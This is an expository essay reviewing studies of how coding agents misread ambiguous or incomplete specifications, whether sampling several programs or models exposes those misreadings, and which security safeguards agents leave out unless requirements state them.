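A contradictory requirement makes demands that no program can meet together. An invented example is "sort the readings in ascending order, largest first", which forces a choice:

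```python
sorted(readings)                 # ascending
sorted(readings, reverse=True)   # largest first
```

The three kinds can overlap, as they do in a real safety specification for a haemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. Hall and Eiers (2026) studied 64 requirements for the machine in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*. One requirement sets the limit for detecting air at 0.2 mL for flows in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min, and another sets it at 0.3 mL for 200 to 400 mL/min. The wording is ambiguous about whether each range includes its ends. If both ranges include 200 mL/min, the requirements contradict each other at that flow. If neither does, they are incomplete because no limit applies there. With 0.25 mL of air at that flow, a version that applies the 0.2 mL limit would detect a problem, and one that applies the 0.3 mL limit would not.

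Different flaws in a description also tend to cause different failures. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) reports that incomplete descriptions often led models to mishandle arguments or input types, while ambiguous ones tended to produce programs that ran normally but followed the wrong logic. Developers can more easily miss these logic errors because the program doesn't crash.

### Ten programs with the same wrong reading

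Many methods for choosing among generated programs assume that mistakes vary from one program to another. *UCoder* (2025), for example, relies on correct programs giving identical outputs and incorrect ones failing in different ways. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested whether that assumption holds when the task description is unclear.

They used three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B) and three benchmarks: MBPP, with 378 short Python exercises; HumanEval, with 164; and LiveCodeBench, with 182 programming-contest problems. They also used versions of each benchmark with deliberately unclear descriptions. For each task, the procedure had four steps:

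1. The model writes a program from the description, then writes another from the same description in a separate attempt, up to a total of ten.
2. The researchers run the programs on the benchmark's test inputs and group those whose outputs all match.
3. If a second group appears, the model has produced more than one behaviour and sampling stops. If all ten programs fall into one group, the model has collapsed onto a single behaviour.
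4. The collapse is harmless if that behaviour passes the original benchmark's tests. If it fails them, Richter and Papadakis call it detrimental semantic collapse.

One of the original MBPP tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests require the largest whole number. Given 3, 7.5 and a word, every program would return 7.5 instead of 3.

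With the original task descriptions, which many researchers treat as clear, detrimental collapse affected about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. With unclear versions of the MBPP descriptions, it affected 23% to 55% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw.

The results for GPT-4.1-mini show how little ten matching programs can be worth. The last column below divides the second figure by the first.

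| Unclear tasks | All ten programs match | All ten match and are wrong | Matching sets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |
| HumanEval | 76.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.3% | 31.9% | 60% |

Results were much better on HumanEval, probably because its descriptions kept their examples of inputs and correct outputs, which clear up some of the unclear wording. LiveCodeBench also has examples, but its problems are hard. Making its descriptions unclear barely changed the rate of detrimental collapse, so most of those failures probably come from difficulty rather than misreading.

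In these figures, "wrong" means wrong by the original benchmark, even after somebody has rewritten the task description. In one task from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the rewritten requirement asks for the product of a number's digits, but the intended program multiplies only the odd ones. Nobody reading the new sentence would think to leave out the even digits, so a model that fails such a task has read the requirement sensibly, and the fault lies with whoever deleted "odd". Some of the 23% to 55% must be of this kind. For a safety specification this is only a partial excuse, because a patient depends on what the doctors needed, even if they wrote down something else.

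Ten samples are also too few to show that a model *always* chooses the same reading. If a second reading comes up with probability ε, the chance that k attempts all miss it is (1 − ε)^k. With ten matching programs, we can rule out at 95% confidence only a second reading that comes up more than about 26% of the time. Lowering that threshold to 1% takes about 300 programs. Richter and Papadakis consider this too expensive for everyday use, at more than $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that is about a dollar per task, which would be a small expense for the few dozen safety requirements of a pump. The larger obstacle is that some readings hardly ever come up. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote 25 programs per task instead of 10, the share of ambiguous MBPP tasks on which all its programs matched fell only from 50.3% to 43.9%.

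### Why questions come too late or not at all

A coding agent could ask about an unclear requirement before it builds anything. In one method, ClarifyGPT, the model writes several programs and asks the user a question only if their outputs differ. If every program follows the same wrong reading, the outputs match, and the user receives one of the programs without being asked anything.

Richter and Papadakis simulated such conversations with GPT-4.1-mini. A second model played the user and used the intended program to answer questions. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the questions raised the share of correct solutions from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% that GPT-4.1-mini achieved with the original descriptions. Detrimental collapse also rose, from 23.0% to 37.3% after one question and 48.7% by the end.

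The questions made the programs more accurate overall. The conversation ends only when the programs agree, so every remaining error is one that they all share. This is why the final figures, 51.3% correct and 48.7% detrimental collapse, add up to 100%, as they do for every benchmark in the simulation. Some programs that were wrong in different ways before the questions were wrong in the same way afterwards, so there was no longer any disagreement to warn of the error.

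Part of the reason is that the questions cover only points on which the sampled programs differ. Two versions of the dose limiter might both count the four hours from the start of the dose, and differ only in whether they accept a request at exactly four hours. Asking the doctors about that boundary would settle the difference, but they would never hear about the more serious mistake of counting from the start of the dose.

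### More disagreement on average

Yang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They built a benchmark called Orchid from 1,304 programming tasks, each with four ambiguous rewrites, and concluded that ambiguity makes models produce programs that behave differently. People checked the rewrites for 328 of the tasks.

Five models each wrote five programs per requirement. The conflict rate is the share of program pairs in which one program passes a test that the other fails. The table gives this rate for the two subsets that people checked. The figures for one model are averages of the five models' separate rates.

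| Subset | Programs compared | Clear requirement | Ambiguous requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| From HumanEval | One model's own | 13.5% | 25.5% |
| From HumanEval | All five models' | 30.60% | 36.45% |
| From BigCodeBench | One model's own | 23.9% | 31.5% |
| From BigCodeBench | All five models' | 51.04% | 57.28% |

Disagreement was 51.04% even for requirements that were supposed to be clear, and ambiguity added only about six points. Ordinary errors probably explain most of the disagreement on clear requirements, since the models solved only between 6% and 48% of the clear BigCodeBench tasks on a first attempt.

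The measure can't distinguish bugs from different interpretations of a requirement. Two programs that interpret it the same way count as conflicting if one has a bug, while programs that interpret it differently don't count as conflicting if both fail the same tests, even when one returns 7 and the other 9. The measure is reasonable for showing how varied the test results are, but poor for counting the interpretations the models found.

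The models are also old. The newest of the five dates from December 2024, and GPT-4 dates from March 2023. GPT-4's success rate on the BigCodeBench subset fell by 29 to 30 points for all four kinds of ambiguity, while no other model lost more than about 10 points on any of them. Something other than the wording may have caused such a large and uniform drop. If so, it also caused part of the six-point rise.

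Richter and Papadakis also found that average disagreement rose by a factor of 2.79 when task descriptions were made ambiguous. Even if that rise is entirely genuine, collapse can still be frequent. Out of every 100 ambiguous MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini produced differing programs on about 50, ten correct programs on 27, and ten wrong programs with matching outputs on 23. Making a description unclear can increase both disagreement and matching wrong outputs, while reducing the number of tasks where all ten programs are correct. A developer who looked only at the average might conclude that disagreement reveals ambiguity, but it does so in about half of these tasks.

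### Whether different models choose the same reading

Richter and Papadakis sampled one model at a time, and another company's model might still choose a different reading. No published study appears to have set out to measure how often different models choose the same wrong reading of an unclear requirement.

Mitsui's experiment provides some evidence on this, although it had a different purpose. It has 40 small tasks, each with one open point and two defensible ways to settle it, such as rejecting a negative radius or computing with it. For 36 tasks, a general rule determined which option was the recorded decision. When the models wrote programs without seeing the rule, Claude Sonnet 5 went against the decision on 10 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 11. Mitsui doesn't compare the two lists, but the tasks chosen for a later test imply that they share at least nine. If the models had chosen independently,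 the expected overlap would have been about three.

The same counts imply that the two models settled the open point differently on at most three of the 36 tasks. If the recorded decisions were what a customer wanted, comparing one program from each model would have revealed at most three of the unwanted choices and missed at least nine.

This is the most direct evidence available, and it comes from fairly recent models from two companies. But the sample is small, and it consists of short exercises adapted from MBPP, whose solutions are public, so both models may have learned the same conventional answer. A language model also drafted the open points. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a second company's model will usually read a requirement differently.

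Mitsui also describes a misreading that both models shared. A set of twelve rules included one that functions should preserve the numeric type of their input and another that they must raise an error for invalid input, including "type violations". With the first rule alone, both models wrote a function for octagonal numbers that correctly returned 29.75 when given 3.5. With all twelve rules, both wrote functions that rejected the decimal as a type violation. Removing the invalid-input rule corrected both programs, while removing any one of the other ten left both wrong. The models interpreted that rule differently in another task, where only one treated two lists of different lengths as invalid input.

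Evidence from ordinary coding tasks supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) pooled programs from ten small models in five families. They found that choosing the programs most similar to the rest tended to select common wrong answers, which they call the "popularity trap". Choosing dissimilar programs worked much better. But they measured similarity mainly from the code's text rather than its behaviour, and they didn't study unclear requirements.

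Multiple-choice tests measure shared wrong answers more directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Like the earlier multiple-choice results, the 87% figure doesn't apply directly to code.

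The choice of models may matter a good deal, because two models with different names may still read a requirement the same way. Tieman and Markou illustrate their measure with four pairs of models on a set of difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time, depending on the pair. Kim and colleagues found two Meta models that chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. One could process images and the other could not, but the first was based on a close relative of the second.

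### Agents that build parts of one program

Agents can also make different choices where a specification leaves something implicit, and these differences matter more when the agents build parts of one program than when each builds a complete version. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents write alternate functions of the same Python class, a unit of code whose functions share stored data. Neither agent saw the other's work or the code that sets up the shared data. The experiment used 51 tasks and removed detail from the specification in steps.

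| Specification | One agent writes everything | Two agents write half each |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% of tests passed | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions, no examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Function names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

In one task, a class had to store students' scores. One agent kept the records in a list and the other in a dictionary, which looks items up by name. Each choice was sensible, but the combined program passed none of its 31 tests, while a single agent's program passed 30.

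Chacón Sartori built much of this divergence into the experiment by telling one agent to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries. Both agents ran the same model, so the study can't show how often agents would diverge without such instructions. The drop from 58.2% to 24.6% is more informative because it suggests that an explicit description can override an agent's habits. The choice between a list and a dictionary hardly matters for complete versions, since a voter compares only their outputs.

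The attempts to repair the combined programs are also relevant to N-version programming. A third agent tried to merge two halves written from the barest specification. When it had only that specification, its programs passed 52.7% of tests, and adding an automatic report of where the halves conflicted didn't change that figure. When it had the full specification and no report, its programs passed 88.9%, about the same as a single agent's. An agent gains little from knowing that two programs disagree if it can't find out which behaviour was intended.

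### Finding unclear requirements through disagreement

When programs disagree, it is worth investigating why. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software translation that passed its checks even though it was wrong. The error was found only because the developers tried a second model to save money and the two models' results differed. The paper treats agreement as weaker evidence because models share training data and defaults.

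Hall and Eiers applied the idea to their haemodialysis requirements. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each requirement into formal logic five times, then used a solver (a program that checks logical formulas) to search for any situation in which two translations gave different results. It found one for 12 of the 64 requirements. These included the requirement with the boundary at 200 mL/min and one that the dialysis fluid be within 33 to 40 °C, where the translations differed on whether exactly 33 and exactly 40 were allowed.

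Disagreement may be easier to see here because the solver compares translations on every possible value, so it finds a difference that exists only at exactly 200 mL/min. Richter and Papadakis compared programs on a fixed set of test inputs, which could easily miss such a difference. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) looks for ambiguity by simulating business processes generated from one text. Its method has a similar limitation because it finds only ambiguities that change the outcomes it monitors on the cases it samples. Mitsui raises another possibility, that collapse is more common in code than in logic.

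The 52 requirements without a disagreement may still be ambiguous. A second reading that the model produces one time in five would be absent from all five samples about a third of the time, and a reading that it never produces would always be absent. Hall and Eiers also did not check the translations against what the machine's designers meant.

Hall and Eiers' method of repairing the 12 requirements also needs care. The model rewrote each one until five new translations agreed, and it succeeded with all 12. But in one original requirement, a pump delivers an anti-clotting drug at "the set rate or set volume", and the rewritten version mentions only the rate. In another, the blood pump cannot be started after a certain step, and the rewritten version adds that it cannot be kept running either. Both changes may be right, but they change the machine's behaviour, and five matching translations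 are no evidence that anyone wanted those changes. It is therefore essential that a person reviews the final wording, as happens in Hall and Eiers' method.

Waiting for disagreement to appear by chance is unreliable, so Mitsui creates it on purpose. A model first lists the points that a requirement leaves open. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that settle the question differently, then looks for an input on which their outputs differ. A person sees the input with both outputs and chooses one of the outputs. That choice becomes an instruction for the agents and a test for their programs.

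For the dose limiter, one throwaway program would count the four hours from the start of a dose and the other from its end. They would give different answers to the 12:10 request, and a doctor could say which is right before any agent builds anything. The two programs would reveal the ambiguity even if every agent would have counted from the start.

In Mitsui's tests, the method found an input that separated the two intended readings for 37 of the 40 open points with each model, although in a few cases the resulting record was unusable or separated the programs for an unrelated reason. Ordinary testing did much worse. Three models wrote 600 test suites in total from the same requirements, and 42.7% of them contained no test that could tell the two readings apart. Reviewing finished work was no better, and reviews of the specification, tests and code together named the open point in only 4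 of 30 attempts.

When the models reviewed the requirement alone, they named the open point that mattered to the experiment in all 30 attempts, but their lists had a median of seven points. Only 17.3% of the points listed concerned the one that mattered, so someone has to answer many questions to settle it. Mitsui didn't measure how much work that takes. Because a model drafted the benchmark's open points, we can also learn little from the perfect score about points that models fail to notice.

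## Safeguards the specification does not mention

The dose limiter's specification doesn't mention negative doses. Without even an unclear sentence to interpret, an agent will check for them only if it thinks to do so. The closest evidence comes from studies of ordinary web applications, in which researchers ask agents for certain features without mentioning security, then look for the protections a careful programmer would have added.

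### Five agents and three web applications

In December 2025 Tenzai, an Israeli startup that sells automated security testing, gave identical prompts to five coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Replit. Each agent built a shop, a forum and a file server. The prompts specified the features and programming tools but gave no security guidance, according to Tenzai's summary for a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026). The company searched the 15 programs for security flaws with code scanners, its own hacking agent and Claude Code, and people verified every finding.

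The table combines counts from SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* with counts from xhack-net's *Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit, Devin*, a personal blog's summary of the test.

| Weakness | What can happen | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side request forgery | A visitor makes the site's server fetch any address, including internal machines that outsiders can't reach | All 5 agents |
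| Cross-site request forgery | Another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user never intended | All 15 programs |
| No limit on login attempts | An attacker can go on guessing passwords | 14 of 15 programs |
| Negative order quantities | A customer orders −3 items and the total drops below zero | 4 of 5 agents |
| Negative product prices | Someone lists a product at a price below zero | 3 of 5 agents |
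| SQL injection | Text that a visitor types runs as a database command | None |
| Cross-site scripting | Text that one visitor types runs as code in another visitor's browser | None |

Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in total (70 according to the talk summary), with 13 to 16 per agent. Tenzai researcher Ori David told Holmes and McLaughlin in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws* that the company had hoped to identify the most secure tool but found no winner.

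Negative orders in the shop are the same kind of input as negative doses in the dose limiter. Digital Today reports that only Codex's shop refused negative orders. A majority vote among any three of the five agents' shops would therefore have accepted them. Running two shops and refusing any order that either one refuses would have worked in four of the ten possible pairs, the ones that include Codex's. Only Codex's and Claude Code's shops refused negative prices, so a majority vote would have refused them in three of the ten possible groups of three, and the two-shop rule would have refused them in seven of the ten pairs.

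All five agents introduced a server-side request forgery vulnerability in an application that Tenzai had designed to elicit one. The application had to show previews of links, so its server had to fetch addresses that users supplied, and the prompt didn't say which addresses were off limits. Each agent took this test once. If each had only a 55% chance of failing, independently of the others, all five would still fail about one time in twenty. The result is good evidence that the omission is common, but it doesn't show whether the agents tend to fail together or each simply fails often.

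Tenzai has a business reason to choose tasks that agents do badly and to describe the results harshly. It wrote in its talk summary that in almost all cases the agents "didn't even try" to add security controls. According to xhack-net, however, two programs had code meant to block forged requests and one of Claude Code's programs had code meant to limit login attempts, though none of it worked. Tenzai's reports of omissions are easier to trust than its tone, because other researchers have found most of the same omissions.

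### Repeated runs

In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each build the same web application six times, three times with FastAPI and three times with Next.js. Both frameworks supply ready-made code for the routine parts of an application. The researchers ran 33 tests on each program, of which 25 covered requirements in the prompts and eight covered protections that were not in the prompts.

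| Protection that nobody requested | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks file names that lead outside the upload folder | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Doesn't reveal which email addresses have accounts | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Handles a negative page number safely | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Rejects a one-letter password | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Limits login attempts | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Sends each of three security instructions to the browser | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

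Except for the password check, every protection was in all twelve programs or in none. Claude Code's programs lacked 4.7 of the eight protections on average, and Codex's lacked 4.8. If each program's gaps had been random, a Claude Code program and a Codex program would have shared about 2.8 of them on average. They actually shared about 4.6. As with the invented list of 100 safeguards, the overlap is higher because some protections are left out more often than others. Combining all twelve programs would have added at most one protection, the password check, to any one of them.

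Twelve programs are a small sample. An agent that limited login attempts in 22% of its programs would still produce twelve in a row without the limit about one time in twenty.

Claude Code always used bcrypt, a popular package for scrambling stored passwords, while Codex always used functions that come with the programming language. Both methods are sound. The agents left out the same safeguards even though they wrote different code for password storage, which nearly every login system includes.

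Programs varied a little more in a test with more agents. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, asked five combinations of coding assistant and model for a small website with a login page. The basic prompt asked for a "production-ready" application but didn't mention security. All five programs protected the database against injected commands. None locked an account after repeated failed logins, and none sent the browser any of the four security headers on the researchers' list. Three hid the login cookie from scripts running on the page, and one protected against forged requests.

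That one program came from GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Copilot running Sonnet 4.5 left the protection out. Singh and colleagues appear to have generated only one program per combination, so the difference could be chance, but a second agent might catch this kind of omission.

Newer models write working code more often, but much of it is still insecure. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* on four models tested in a study funded by the security company Checkmarx. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved 83% to 95% of 200 coding tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the security weakness the task tested for. Stronger models have come out since the study in July 2026, so these figures may be out of date.

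### Nine scripts and one reviewer

The overlap is harder to interpret in Kahn and Hastings's study because they had a reviewer list whatever weaknesses it noticed, whereas Ong and Vikati chose their eight protections in advance. Kahn and Hastings gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same prompts for three Python scripts, one to collect prices from a web page, one to send emails from a template, and one to sort new files into folders. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts, listing up to five security problems in each, and then merged its 45 findings into 17 types.

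Nine of the 17 types appeared in code from all three models, and 14 appeared in code from at least two. Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk depends on the kind of task and not on the model.

Chance could account for much of this overlap. The three models' lists contain 13, 14 and 12 types. If each list were a random selection from the 17, the expected number of types on all three would be

17 × (13/17) × (14/17) × (12/17) ≈ 7.6

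Nine or more would occur about 18% of the time, or 11% if we count only sets of lists that together cover all 17 types, as the real lists do.

This baseline may overstate the overlap expected by chance, because it assumes that the reviewer could only have reported these 17 types. If 30 types were plausible, random lists of the same lengths would share only 2.4 on average, and an overlap of nine would be remarkable. Nobody knows how many types were plausible, so the overlap neither establishes shared habits nor rules them out.

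Claude Code's review of the scripts is a more serious problem. It reported 45 findings from nine scripts, so it reached the limit of five on every script. A weakness missing from a script's list may therefore still be in the script. The limit also made it likely that the three models would have similar totals. A single reviewer may look for the same problems in every email script, which would make the models seem alike even if their code differed. Kahn and Hastings did not confirm the findings by hand. Their counts also contain a small error. The counts of 13, 14 and 12 add up to 39, but nine types in three models, five in two and three in one add up to 40.

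The weaknesses that recurred within a single task are more informative. All three email scripts inserted text from the recipient list into the message unsafely. All three file sorters used folder names from a settings file without checking them, so someone who altered that file could send documents anywhere on the computer. All three price collectors fetched any address they were given, the same weakness that every agent had in Tenzai's test. This is a defect in a public server, where strangers supply the address, but a script that an office worker runs for herself is supposed to fetch the page she names.

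### Shared habits and individual ones

In a larger study, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses that each model repeated across programs. They had six models write 900 web applications of five kinds, such as shops and blogs, and used scanners to find weaknesses in the code. They then measured how often a weakness found with a feature, such as account registration, recurred with that feature in other programs. The table gives the recurrence scores.

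| Model | Other programs with the feature | Same task, reworded | Same kind of application | Other kinds of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 23% | 34% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 21% | 32% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 25% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 30% | 36% | 53% |
| Composer | 44% | 36% | 46% | 57% |
| Grok | 31% | 12% | 28% | 57% |

For every model, the score for other kinds of application is higher than for the same kind. Kordonsky and colleagues take this as a sign that models carry coding habits from one project to another. Part of the difference may arise because four other kinds of application offer more weaknesses to match than one does. Every model's lowest score is for reworded tasks, so changing the wording of a request seems to change many of the weaknesses.

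The researchers also compared each model's programs with another model's profile of recurring weaknesses. That profile covered 16.4 percentage points fewer of the programs' weaknesses than the model's own profile did, or roughly three-quarters as many. On this measure, models share much of their profiles, and a smaller part is specific to each model. The shared part may include weaknesses that scanners report in almost any web application.

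Scanners are also poor at detecting missing safeguards. Ong and Vikati ran several on their twelve programs and got no findings, although all twelve allowed unlimited password guesses. Some scanner rules check for missing protections, and the profiles Kordonsky and colleagues built include one for missing rate limits. But most of the weaknesses in those profiles are probably unsafe code that a model wrote rather than safeguards it left out.

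Tenzai's test suggests that this distinction matters. The prompts described permissions in detail, but the agents still made mistakes in the more complicated rules. According to xhack-net, Codex's shop checked who owned an order only if the user was a shopper, so other kinds of user could read anyone's orders. Claude Code's shop checked ownership for logged-in users but let people who weren't logged in delete products. Both programs failed to check permission, but on different requests, so in a group of three, two correct programs could outvote either one.

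Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a similar mix of shared and individual flaws in a test of Claude, Codex and Gemini. Some flaws recurred across the agents, but only Claude's program had a way to bypass the two-factor login check. The evidence is thin, but agents seem to differ more in how they get a safeguard wrong than in which safeguards they leave out.

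### Why agents leave out the same safeguards

Models may omit the same safeguards because they learn from much the same public code. *Broken by Default* (2026) proposes this explanation for a mistake in C programs. A program often works out how much memory to reserve by multiplying two numbers. If the result is too large to store, it wraps round to a small number, so the program reserves too little memory and may overwrite other data. Public C code rarely guards against this, and the models consistently failed to do so too. Kahn and Hastings also suggest that models settle on similar patterns for similar tasks.

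Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A direct test would train models on code with and without a particular safeguard. An easier test would compare how often each safeguard appears in public code with how often models write it. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the five models that reviewed code in *Broken by Default* caught 70 of 89 flaws.

Frameworks may also determine which protections a program ends up with, and Ong and Vikati partly test this. Both agents passed more than 90% of the tests of stated requirements with FastAPI, but only about 74% with Next.js. The gap was 23 points for Claude Code and, calculated from their figures, 17 for Codex. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the 23-point gap to six tests on which FastAPI supplies the protection automatically. With Next.js, the agents had to write those protections themselves and often got them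 wrong. In two of three Next.js programs, for example, Claude Code's upload page accepted a file type that the prompt had told it to reject.

The two frameworks also use different programming languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of built-in protections. It is most informative about requirements that the prompts stated. For unstated requirements, the result is at least consistent with the explanation. Finished programs built with either framework had no login limits or security headers, so neither framework added them by default.

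Tenzai attributes the absence of SQL injection to built-in protections, but the experiment by Singh and colleagues complicates that explanation. Their prompt ruled out the software layer that usually writes database commands for the programmer, and all five programs still kept users' text separate from the commands. The models had evidently learned to do this without the layer, although standard database libraries make the safe method almost as easy as the unsafe one.

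The idea that agents do only what the prompt asks has the most experimental support, because researchers can test it by adding a request. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 build six applications once without a section of security requirements and once with one, and confirmed 51 weaknesses in the first set and 24 in the second. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, limits on request rates or resources appeared in none of the baseline files and in 16 files that a model wrote when given security requirements.

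Taken literally, though, the explanation is wrong, because Claude Code and Codex scrambled passwords and blocked file names that lead outside the upload folder every time without being asked. A request isn't always enough either. In *Broken by Default*, telling the models to guard against overflow made no measurable difference to the memory mistake. Even when an added sentence does produce the safeguard, we still don't know why it was missing before. The sentence may have reminded the model of a danger or made clear that extra code was welcome. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), models wrote their own reminders by listing likely weaknesses before they wrote the code. This reduced the targeted weaknesses by only 1.9% on average, although the reduction was 12.4% for GPT-4o. The reminders worked better when they named the right weakness and explained how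 to avoid it.

A combination of the three explanations fits these results best. Agents seem to include a protection if it usually accompanies the feature in public code or comes with their tools, and to leave out most others until somebody asks for them. That would explain why password scrambling always appears and login limits almost never do. It might also explain why all of Ong and Vikati's programs handled a negative page number safely while four of Tenzai's five shops accepted a negative order. However, the two tests used different versions of the agents.

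If this is right, shared omissions should be fairly predictable. For the dose limiter, agents would be more likely to omit a check for negative amounts if published dosing code usually lacks one. Researchers could test the idea by choosing pairs of similar checks, one common in public code and one rare, and asking several agents to write the features without mentioning either check.

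## Safety requirements that are written down

Coding agents almost never limit login attempts unless somebody asks, so the obvious remedy for a shared omission is to add the missing safeguard to the specification. An engineer who wants the dose limiter to refuse negative doses could add any of these sentences:

- A general reminder: "Follow best practice for safe medical software."
- A named weakness: "Avoid improper input validation." This is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types.
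- A testable rule: "Accept a dose only if it is above 0 and no more than 10 units."

An agent given only the reminder still has to think of the danger, choose a safeguard and code it correctly. Naming the weakness narrows down the danger, but the agent still has to choose the safeguard. An agent given the rule only has to code it, and a tester can check the code by requesting doses of −5, 0 and 10 units.

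The wording of a rule still matters. Suppose the engineer had written "Refuse any dose below 0" alongside the existing limit of 10. In most programming languages a faulty calculation can produce a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false:

```python
dose = float("nan")
dose > 10 or dose < 0    # False: no reason to refuse, so the dose gets through
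0 < dose <= 10           # False: no reason to accept, so the limiter refuses
```

If five agents translated the "refuse" wording literally, all five programs would have this gap, and tests with ordinary numbers would not reveal it. The "accept only if" wording closes the gap, even if the engineer does not know about NaN.

### What a reminder or a named weakness adds

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, compared general reminders with named weaknesses on a benchmark called SusVibes. Its 186 tasks come from open-source Python projects. The researchers made each one as follows:

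1. They find a change in which programmers fixed a known vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. They return to the version just before the fix and delete the feature that contained the vulnerability.
3. A language model writes a request for the missing feature, without mentioning the danger.
4. A coding agent builds the feature. Its solution works if it passes the project's ordinary tests, and it is secure if it also passes the tests for the vulnerability.

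Of the early agents, Claude Sonnet 4 in a harness called SWE-agent was the best at writing working code. It produced working solutions for 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% were also secure, even though the agent had been given a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then tried two more specific instructions with the same agent.

| Instruction | Working | Working and secure | Share of working solutions that are secure |
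|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| The agent first picks likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| The researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Naming the weakness raised the number of secure solutions from 22 to 28. Some of that gain could be chance. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) reports repeated runs on part of the benchmark and recommends allowing two to three percentage points of uncertainty in any score.

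The agent often identified the relevant type of weakness and then wrote code that had it anyway, so forgetting the danger doesn't seem to be its main problem. When the agent picked its own list of weakness types, it chose about seven per task, although a task had only 1.1 on average. For solutions that worked but were insecure, the lists included 56% of the relevant weaknesses.

Naming a vulnerability in the specification may not be enough to prevent it. In one task, the agent had to write a function that checks passwords for Django, a web framework. Its function returned immediately if an account had no usable password. This reply was measurably faster than the one for a username that didn't exist, so an attacker could use the timing to find out which usernames were real. An agent warned about timing leaks would still have to notice that the early return causes one. Requiring the function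 to do the same amount of work in both cases would directly forbid the early return.

SusVibes has no version with testable rules. The nearest evidence is Ong and Vikati's experiment, in which the agents met most of the requirements in the prompts but included only about two-fifths of the protections that the prompts didn't request. The stated and unstated requirements were different, so the gap may not come entirely from whether they were written down, but it is much larger than the gain in SusVibes from naming a weakness.

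The SusVibes percentages are not typical of ordinary code, because human programmers had already made a security mistake in every feature the benchmark includes. Such features are probably harder than most to implement securely.

### Newer models on the same tasks

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, regularly runs new agents on SusVibes. It excludes 21 tasks whose security tests are unreasonably strict, such as one that required the exact wording of an error message. The agents get a general reminder to follow good security practice. The newest published scores, from September, are in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026) by Compagna, who works for Endor Labs.

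| Agent | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% |

This is a big improvement in under a year, but more than half of the best agent's working solutions still contain the vulnerability.

These scores may slightly understate the agents' ability. Endor Labs counts a solution as a failure if the agent copied the known fix or recalled it from training, but an agent that recalled a fix might also have found it unaided. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), Opus 5 scores 46.4% when such solutions count as passes, so its ability on unfamiliar code probably lies between 32.4% and 46.4%.

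### Tasks that no agent made secure

Two agents that each write secure code for a third of the tasks could succeed on the same third or on different ones. Zhao and colleagues found that models differed in which types of weakness they avoided best. Kimi K2, for instance, did better on cryptography and Gemini 3 Pro on access control. This is evidence against complete overlap, though some of the comparisons rest on very few tasks.

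Compagna's spring results cover 13 combinations of harness and model on 179 tasks. For 59 of the tasks, at least one combination produced a secure solution, and for 22 of those 59, only one did. Compagna concludes that different combinations have "distinct, non-overlapping security strengths".

That conclusion is too strong. The published percentages imply 209 secure solutions in total. The table compares their distribution with the one expected if outcomes were independent and every task were equally hard.

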